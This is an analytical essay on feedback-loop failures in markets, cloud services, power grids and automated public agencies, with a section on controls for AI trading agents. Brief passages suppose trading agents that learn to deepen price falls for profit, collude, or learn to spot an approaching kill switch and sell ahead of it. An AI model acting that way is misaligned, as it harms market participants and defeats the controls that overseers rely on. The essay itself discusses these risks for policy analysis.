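The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has warned about both correlated and manipulative AI trading. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, described two imaginary trading programs, Val and Flo, in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Val estimates what assets are worth. If it outperforms people, investors will move their money to programs like it, and firms will converge on the most profitable design. The market would become more efficient but less able to absorb a surprise. Flo predicts other traders' orders. It could learn that turmoil is profitable and deliberately worsen a fall in prices, much as the planning speculators later did in Dou's simulations.

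Hall presented the drift towards similar programs as an intuition and thought that AI might make markets more diverse at first. He said he was describing possible future risks, not anything he saw in the market. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 his tone had sharpened, though he was still describing possible risks. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

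Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, made a similar argument in *Agents of change* in June 2026 (Breeden, 2026). She said that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches.

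The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions, and warned that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial firms. However, its summary links these developments to cyber and operational risks, and does not identify any market fall caused by AI traders.

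Practitioners can reply that autonomous trading is still far off. Breeden cited a review by an industry standards body and accepted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. A Dutch survey cited by Hall found that firms trading with their own money widely used machine learning but relied mainly on simple statistical methods, not neural networks. Few European firms reported using AI for high-frequency trading in 2025. Firms have good reasons to be cautious, because an unpredictable program can lose their money and their managers are responsible if it breaks the rules.

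Some weak evidence points the other way. Aldridge and Krawciw found that nearly every finance professional they polled knew of AI agents in use somewhere in their firm. But they recruited respondents through an open LinkedIn poll, and an agent that only summarises research would count the same as one that trades.

The reply is convincing about trading firms today, though Breeden cautioned that their practice could change quickly. It does not cover small investors, who can act alike without autonomous trading if they ask the same chatbot and place the orders themselves. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors cited by Kohli, 22 per cent used AI tools to help with portfolio decisions.

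## Failures that continue after their cause has gone

A flash crash soon reverses, as in May 2010, because a low enough price attracts buyers. But when a computer service slows down, its users keep sending requests, often more than before, and the delay doesn't bring in extra machines. The service can therefore stay down long after engineers have repaired the original fault.

In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a heavily loaded system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named the pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

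### How repeated requests keep a service down

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 21 failures of this kind at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. In more than half, programs kept the failure going by repeating failed requests.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background interference cuts its capacity to 600, so requests start to queue. Senders that have waited too long repeat their requests, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load stays at 1,400, because every request still waits long enough for its sender to repeat it.

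Whether a failure outlasts its cause depends on how long the interference lasts. Suppose each sender repeats a request once if it gets no reply within two seconds, and the service processes requests in order, including those whose senders have stopped waiting. Ten seconds of interference leave 1,000 requests in the queue, which clears about three seconds after capacity returns. Twenty seconds of interference leave about 6,200, including repeats. Even at full capacity, a new request then waits more than six seconds, so its sender repeats it, and the queue keeps growing by 400 requests a second.

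Emptying the queue ends the failure at once. New requests get prompt answers, so nobody repeats them, and the load drops back to 700 a second. Turning away some new requests also works, but the operator must admit fewer than 500 a second, since each may arrive twice. A service that always received fewer than 500 would recover from any temporary overload on its own. Huang and colleagues, using terms from the earlier paper, call such a service stable and one that receives 700 vulnerable, even though the vulnerable service may run well for years.

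Companies run vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. If its answers then come too late to refill the cache, the cache stays empty.

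It is hard to tell how close a large system is to this point. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, but demonstrates the method on a deliberately simple example. Huang and colleagues found that at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable failures. That proportion is rough, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages and many reports are vague about what kept the failure going.

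### The internet's congestion collapse of 1986

Engineers met this problem long before it had its present name. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers on the early internet resent a packet when no acknowledgement arrived in time. On a crowded link the acknowledgements were late, so the computers sent extra copies of packets, many of which had already arrived. These copies filled the link, keeping it as busy as ever while it delivered almost no new data.

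Van Jacobson and Michael Karels, who investigated the collapse, changed the rules for sending data. A computer that lost a packet now cut its sending rate sharply and raised it again only gradually. Congestion therefore reduced the load that caused it, so the feedback damped congestion instead of amplifying it.

Brooker (2021), an engineer, recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but objected that it overstated how new its subject was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The objection is fair, but this knowledge did not prevent the same kind of failure at Amazon in 2025.

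### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other organisations, disrupted many of its customers. Heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which gives detailed timings but no queue lengths.

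The failure began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up the numerical address of a machine that will answer. One automated process regularly makes a new list of these machines. Three copies of a second process, which AWS calls Enactors, publish the lists independently, so updates continue if one copy fails.

One Enactor was running unusually slowly. It checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it published the list, a second Enactor published a much newer one and started deleting old lists. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second Enactor deleted because of its age. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, this deletion emptied DynamoDB's address record and left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from publishing a replacement.

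In this conflict, two programs acted once in an unlucky order, without a feedback loop. The empty record was a shared fault that affected every program that needed the database. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours later.

One reason was a loop in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine, a time-limited record that it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. EC2 does not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while the database was unreachable. Virtual servers already running carried on normally.

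At 2:25 a.m. the management program began to set up the leases again. There were so many that attempts expired before the program could finish them, which added more attempts to the queue. The program could make no progress, even though the address records were correct again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", much the same term that engineers used for the internet's failure in 1986.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines running the management program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every physical machine had a lease. This part of the outage closely fits the definition of a metastable failure because it outlasted its trigger by about three hours and ended after engineers removed the queued work.

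Later delays that morning were ordinary. New virtual servers need network settings, and the program that distributes them faced a large backlog once launches resumed. The backlog slowed everything down until 10:36 a.m., but it shrank as the program worked through it, and AWS does not report that it created more work.

The backlog did, however, disrupt the load balancers, which share out traffic among servers. A checking program tests the equipment regularly and removes anything that fails. It was testing new servers whose network settings had not arrived, so healthy equipment failed one test and passed the next. Repeatedly removing equipment and putting it back overloaded the checking program and delayed its tests. The delays triggered an automatic rule that took more capacity out of service, and some customers no longer had enough servers for their traffic.

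At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the rule that automatically removed equipment and brought the healthy equipment back. AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors, an hour before network settings were arriving at normal speed. The errors stopped while the settings were still delayed, which is good evidence that the automatic removals had caused most of them.

A repair rule in Redshift, a data-analysis service, caused the longest delay. The rule automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired. During the outage the replacements could not start, so groups of machines waiting for them stayed unavailable. AWS finished restoring the groups at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it had repaired the address records.

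### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes a cascade, with no single root cause, in which excessive voltage disconnected generators and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. It was the first European blackout of this kind.

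The loop depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long transmission lines supply it when they carry little current. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing it that morning, so the grid lost some of its protection against high voltage whenever one of them disconnected.

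Half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and switched on more lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that these steps stopped the swings but raised voltages in Spain. While voltages were low during the swings, operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand.

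Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, this cut would have reduced absorption by about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. Protective equipment first disconnected a plant near Granada that had been absorbing another 165 megavars. The rest followed quickly, according to the panel's timings.

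| Time on 28 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects 355 megawatts near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
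| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stops exporting power |

The last link was lost 27 seconds after the first protective disconnection. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage in the final 38 seconds, because manual control was too slow.

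The timings leave some doubt about when the feedback loop became self-sustaining. Nineteen seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the next large one, and small rooftop solar systems were also disconnecting, which increased the flow to local grids and raised the voltage further. The Granada plant may therefore have been only one of several causes of the disconnections near Badajoz. The third group followed within about a second, which looks much more like a self-sustaining cascade. The panel's simulations support this reading, since they showed that a larger reserve of equipment able to control reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

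*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects some commentators' claims that renewable energy or a lack of inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) caused the blackout. It quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have fallen out of step with Europe even with significantly more inertia. Wind and solar plants can adjust their reactive power to steady the voltage, but Spain did not require them to. Some of the conventional plants that were supposed to control the voltage also did less than the rules required.

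The high voltage ended when the grid collapsed, but operators did not fully restore Spain's transmission system until about 4 a.m. the next day. Many power stations need electricity from the grid to start, and that electricity comes from stations that are already running. Operators therefore had to begin with help from France and Morocco and with a few plants that can start without outside power. Several local restarts failed. The blackout resembles a metastable failure in this respect, although the loop that kept the grid down differed from the one that brought it down.

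### When protection spreads the failure

Disconnecting a power plant when voltage is high protects its equipment, and removing a faulty server spares customers from errors. Both actions also take away something the rest of the system needs. A plant's owner bears the full cost of a burnt-out transformer but only a small part of the cost of a national blackout, so the owner has good reason to disconnect early.

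Some protective settings in Spain were unreasonable even for the individual plant. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the transmission line at the Granada plant was at 417.9 kilovolts when the plant disconnected, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. The plant's protection had responded to the voltage at its own transformer. The panel found that many plants' settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, and the Government of Spain (2025) also concluded that some disconnections were improper.

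Correct settings would probably have delayed the cascade and might have prevented it, but they would have left little room for error. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow its rules and still disconnect just above the operator's upper limit.

AWS plans to address the same weakness in its load balancers by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when tests fail. Servers that fail a test can still be removed, but many failed tests at once will no longer remove most of the service. Some customers may reach a faulty server as a result, but this is usually better than having too few servers for everyone.

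### Shedding load

In more than 55 per cent of the metastable failures surveyed by Huang and colleagues, engineers ended the failure partly by reducing the load directly, for example by rejecting requests. This remedy suits a feedback loop sustained by excess work, but it may have made the failure in the Iberian grid worse.

Both countries had automatic plans to disconnect customers in an emergency, and the panel found that these worked as designed. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, when cutting demand restores the balance. Here the immediate danger was high voltage, and cutting demand lightens the load on transmission lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Enlit reports that the Spanish government's investigators thought disconnecting customers might have contributed to the surge for this reason. The panel recommended new defence plans that respond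 to fast changes in voltage.

Limiting load also helped during recovery. Grid operators had to reconnect customers in stages, because if demand had returned faster than generation, it could have shut down the small areas they had just restarted. AWS kept its limits on requests for new virtual servers after the management program had recovered. It started relaxing them at 11:23 a.m. and removed the last at 1:50 p.m.

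Shedding load also means deciding whose work can wait. In Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, AWS delayed tasks that nobody was waiting for so that it could answer immediate requests sooner. AWS could also clear the queue of lease attempts without losing anything important, because the management program would create new ones. A public agency, however, cannot delete benefit claims to clear a backlog.

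## Pauses, limits and the time people need to react

AWS's engineers had hours to work out that they needed to empty a queue, but Spain's grid operators had less than half a minute to react after the first large plant disconnected.

To stop a feedback loop in time, a person must notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the loop causes serious damage. The time available depends on the size of the first shock, the loop gain and the duration of each trip round the loop. With a gain of 1.2, as in the earlier example of market makers who cancelled half their offers, a 10-cent fall grows to more than $10 after 16 trips. The table shows what this means for someone who needs five minutes to react.

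| Duration of one trip | Time until the fall passes $10 | Size of the fall after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.16 seconds | Far more than $10 |
| 1 second | 16 seconds | Far more than $10 |
| 1 minute | 16 minutes | About $1 |
| 1 day | 16 days | 10 cents |

Faster staff could help if one trip around the feedback loop takes a minute, and perhaps if it takes a second and somebody is already watching and ready to intervene. If it takes 10 milliseconds, only another automatic system can act in time.

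### Price jumps too fast for people

Many price movements end before anyone could notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 cases from 2006 to 2011 in which a share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that people often need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2013 under a different title.

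The sizes of the jumps that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, a statistical pattern common in slower price movements. The pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter jumps. They took this as a sign that people stop taking part at these speeds and programs trade only with one another.

Their explanation is a model in which traders crowd into the same strategies. Each strategy responds to the last *m* price movements, and the market has 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs can consider only a short price history, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 1,000 programs will put an average of about 62 on each one, and programs with the same strategy will buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, rather than to its square root as they would if the programs acted independently.

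*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) offers a simpler explanation based on US rules for routing orders. These rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose buyers on exchange A want 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 100 at $9.80, while buyers on exchange B want 100 at $10.00 and 500 at $9.99. A trader in a hurry to sell 400 shares can send 100 to B and 300 to A at the same moment. The last 100 sell for $9.80, although buyers on B would have paid $9.99. One trader's decision has lowered the price on A by 2 per cent without any other program reacting.

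This kind of instruction is called an intermarket sweep order. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 jumps from four volatile months. They attributed 68 per cent to sweep orders and another 5 per cent to exchanges' routing of orders, and could not classify the rest. They still thought high-frequency traders were the likely source, since ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders, but a jump caused by one careless order from a fast firm does not involve a feedback loop.

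Braun, Fiegen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), which examined 5,529 jumps in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, the best price on offer moved by at least 0.5 per cent in a single step, which they attributed in each case to one large order. However, their data recorded times only to the nearest second, and the best offer can also disappear because its owner cancels it. Golub and colleagues found that in 38 per cent of their cases the best offers disappeared without a trade, faster than the public price feed could report. Some of those cancellations may have been reactions to other programs.

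Thin order books seem to matter more than reactions. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) covers 100 heavily traded US shares in each of 2014 and 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before a price jump, and the largest price steps tended to follow very little trading. Many jumps came just after the main session opened or closed, when there are few standing offers. Henrichs and colleagues did not have complete order books, so they could not rule out other causes.

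The jumps are therefore good evidence that prices can move too fast for people to intervene, but poor evidence that feedback between programs is common at that speed. They also tend to be small, with an average change of 2.45 per cent in Golub's sample. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the jumps they studied had almost reversed after a single trade.

### Citigroup's fourteen minutes

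*Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, a paper for a UK government review, argued that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt a crash that lasted only a few seconds. On 2 May 2022, staff at the US bank Citigroup took almost 14 minutes to stop their mistaken order. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the two main UK financial regulators, later fined the bank's London business a total of £61.6 million.

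According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This created an order for $444 billion. The trader checked the total in another field, which showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a default price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

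The software then showed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader did not scroll down before dismissing all the warnings that traders could override. A final window gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The regulators criticised the design of the long list, but a clearer one might not have helped, since the trader also accepted the final window, which was short and contained the crucial number.

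Automatic limits did much better. Some blocked $255 billion of the order before trading began. The program selling the shares was spreading its sales over the whole day, and other limits suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had started. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 per cent below its previous close.

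The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When staff on that desk saw the market fall, they called colleagues and checked the news to find out why. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the order had ended and followed up four hours later.

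Selling began at 8:56:40. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the bank's position was almost $1.9 billion away from the expected figure, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Noticing took more than ten minutes, and tracing and cancelling the order took about three. Even an instant cancellation at 9:07 would have come after the index had fallen.

The regulators say only that the fall "coincided" with the sale, and do not report how other firms' programs responded. Feedback may have enlarged the fall, but the case is better evidence about human checks than about feedback. A limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident whatever other firms did. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had installed it in London. Another limit suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5 per cent. Staff raised it to 15 per cent in March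 2020 because of the pandemic and did not review it until after the incident.

### How circuit breakers buy time

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits activity when a measure passes a set level. It takes effect without anyone having to notice a problem, and it can then give people time to decide what to do.

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988 in response to the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. If it reaches 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

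A fast crash can stop short of the threshold for halting the whole market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 9.2 per cent, less than the 10 per cent then needed to trigger a halt. The five-second pause that day came from a separate rule in the futures market. In *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), the stock exchange IEX recalled a consensus that a market-wide halt would have been better. Regulators later lowered the threshold.

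They also introduced price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, during most of the day, the band extends 5 per cent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, nobody can sell for less than $38, which rules out one-cent sales like those of Accenture shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so it slows a long fall but doesn't prevent it.

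Exchanges can also cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices, as they did in 2010. Their staff can do this hours later, so it does not require quick reactions, but it cannot stop a feedback loop that is still running.

### When a halt makes selling worse

On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds. When some of those shares are not trading, arbitrageurs cannot be sure what the fund is worth or protect themselves by selling the shares. So a pause that helps sellers of one share can drive away buyers of a fund that owns it.

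China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 per cent and closing the market for the day when the index fell 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index fell 5 per cent, trading paused, and the index reached the 7 per cent threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it passed both thresholds again, and the session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*).

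Chen and colleagues built a model to explain why selling can speed up as a market nears the threshold at which a circuit breaker halts trading. Suppose an investor has borrowed money to hold shares, and the market is down by 6 per cent. If the fall reaches 7 per cent, trading will stop and the investor will be unable to sell however bad the news becomes, so it is safer to sell now. That sale brings the market closer to the threshold, which gives other borrowers more reason to sell. This feedback loop, created by the circuit breaker itself, is often called the magnet effect.

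The magnet effect also makes it hard to choose a threshold from past data. Data from before the rule existed contain no selling by people afraid of a halt. If a regulator sets the threshold at 5 per cent because the market rarely fell that far in a day during that period, it will trigger more often than the regulator expects.

However, the model assumes a market that works perfectly, with no panic or faulty programs for a halt to correct, so its results were bound to emphasise the drawbacks of halts. Even so, a tighter threshold in the model has a possible benefit: it makes very large differences between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models in which some traders know more than others give more support to circuit breakers.

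Evidence from real markets is mixed. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports that volatility and trading increase as the market approaches a halt, which fits the model. The data came from E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020, according to *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey). But a market close to a 7 per cent loss is usually already in turmoil, and that alone might make prices swing more. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that in Chinese futures, volatility and the probability of a fall stayed stable when a halt was imminent, but sudden price jumps became more likely.

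Researchers also disagree about the four market-wide halts in the United States in March 2020. WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before each halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The exchanges have an interest in showing that their rules work. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of malfunction before the halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them. Both could be right, since trading can become calmer after an unnecessary halt.

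A halt is most likely to help when programs are selling because the price is falling and potential buyers need time to arrive, as in the E-mini market in 2010. If investors simply want to own fewer shares, a pause doesn't change that and may make them want to sell sooner. Chen recommends wider price thresholds for halts in markets that are normally volatile, and says regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

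### Controls proposed for AI agents

Existing halts and price bands apply to AI agents as they do to any other trader. The market-wide kill switch that Breeden raised would add to these safeguards by limiting or stopping trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England could use its simulations of agents to examine this idea, but Breeden reported no results in June 2026.

Such a switch could have the same weakness as China's rule, because agents that learned to recognise an approaching shutdown would have a reason to sell before it. If the switch stopped only AI agents, it would also remove any agents that were buying. The authorities would also need a quick way to tell which orders came from agents.

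Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic". If an agent takes ten actions a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the agent needs five full-time checkers. They would also have to check each action more carefully than the Citigroup trader checked a single order. Human approval makes more sense for a few large or irreversible actions.

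A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given period. If two agents react to each other every 10 milliseconds, limiting each to one action a minute lengthens the loop in the table from a fraction of a second to about a quarter of an hour. With thousands of agents the limit helps less, because agents that have not yet used their allowance can continue the fall. A rate limit also slows agents that would have bought.

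Companies have used rate limits, though not on markets full of AI agents. AWS's limits on incoming work helped end its outage in 2025, and Citigroup's systems suspended orders 226 times in May 2022 because they were sending messages too fast. The AWS case is evidence that a rate limit can break a feedback loop, while the Citigroup case shows only that it can reduce the damage from a mistaken order.

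Another option is to stagger responses, so that agents act on the same event at different times. Suppose 1,000 agents each decide to sell 100 shares after a bad report, and new buyers want 10,000 shares a minute. If the agents all sell at once, 100,000 shares reach the order book. If they spread their sales evenly over ten minutes, the new buyers can buy all the shares as they are offered.

The evidence on staggering trades comes from simulations and is mixed. In Kohli's simulation, giving agents different risk rules, so that they sold at different times, reduced market falls. In Zhao's, spreading out leveraged funds' orders increased volatility. Staggering probably works best when outsiders cannot tell how much selling is still to come. Neither simulation used language models as traders.

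It also matters who can impose such controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. An organisation that runs every agent in a system, such as an insurer with its own claims software, can change any of them. When several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own agents, and they depend on agreed rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, and that automated activity may overwhelm human oversight before people can intervene.

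A trading firm that delays its agents' sales while prices are falling will get a worse price if its competitors do not wait. It therefore has little reason to stagger its sales alone, even if every firm would lose less money if they all did so. An exchange could require all its members to stagger their sales, but those members may also trade on other exchanges that have no such rule.

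## Mass errors by automated public agencies

Public agencies usually have far more time to correct mistakes than trading firms or grid operators do. A wrong benefit decision harms one household, and an official can often reverse it the following week. Yet several agencies have let software repeat the same mistake for months or years.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

In Australia, people on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the government reduces their payments accordingly. The tax office holds employers' figures, which often give only a total for the year. From July 2015 to November 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt divided each total evenly among the fortnights of the job and compared the result with what the person had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) points out that many recipients work casually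 or for only part of the year, so their average income is unlikely to match what they earned in a given fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims the full $500. She was entitled to those payments and owes nothing. But averaging her $13,000 over the year gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight, which would have cut her benefit by $200. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, this produces a false debt of $2,600.

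*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, describes how the scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Under the old system, staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches a year and could require employers to supply pay records. The new system left recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs held six or seven years earlier. If they did not reply, initially within 21 days, the software used the average. The department planned 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17.

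In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), a judge who approved a settlement with the victims, put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million of this. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

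In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income, and recipients filed a class action the same month. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia in the next government, credits a Federal Court ruling with ending the scheme.

Robodebt was not a feedback failure by the test of whether cutting the loop would have prevented it. The software calculated each debt from one person's tax and benefit records, so it would have produced the same debts even if no debt could affect a later calculation. Robodebt most closely resembles a shared fault, although the software correctly applied the rule it was given. The rule itself was bad, and staff had already applied it by hand to 100,000 cases before full automation began in September 2016. Automation made the rule easier to apply on a large scale. At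 20,000 cases a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to decide unemployment claims and detect fraud. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) reports that MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and 400 employees. A state document described the system as designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

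By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. When the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93 per cent of the fraud determinations were wrong (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5 per cent.

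The agency attributed 72 per cent of those reversals, nearly 5,000 cases, to averaged quarterly wages. This was much the same mistake as Robodebt's. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings in March. The state auditor also found that MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then later reversed its own approvals and demanded the money back. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a further fault in importing data, which meant that the system often accused people without the information it needed.

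The lower error rate in cases with staff involvement suggests that people caught some mistakes, though these cases may have been clearer to begin with. Almost half the findings reviewed were still wrong. A staff member who sees only an averaged wage cannot tell that the person earned all the money in one month.

Claimants sued in April 2015, and that August the agency ended automatic fraud decisions, which it had been making for about 22 months. As with Robodebt, no false accusation depended on an earlier one. Malik and colleagues discuss both MiDAS and the 2010 flash crash, but they say MiDAS made mistakes systematic, while the trading programs made harm spread faster.

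### Dutch childcare benefits and US health insurance

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. By a widely used estimate, it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. A risk-scoring program helped choose whom to investigate. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a paper on how automation can weaken political control, reports that the program used characteristics such as dual nationality. Officials could in theory clear the families it selected, but in practice treated them as guilty.

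The program affected who came under suspicion, but the harsh repayment rule came from how officials and judges interpreted the law, so a family picked at random would have faced the same demand. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the strict interpretation it had upheld for years. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

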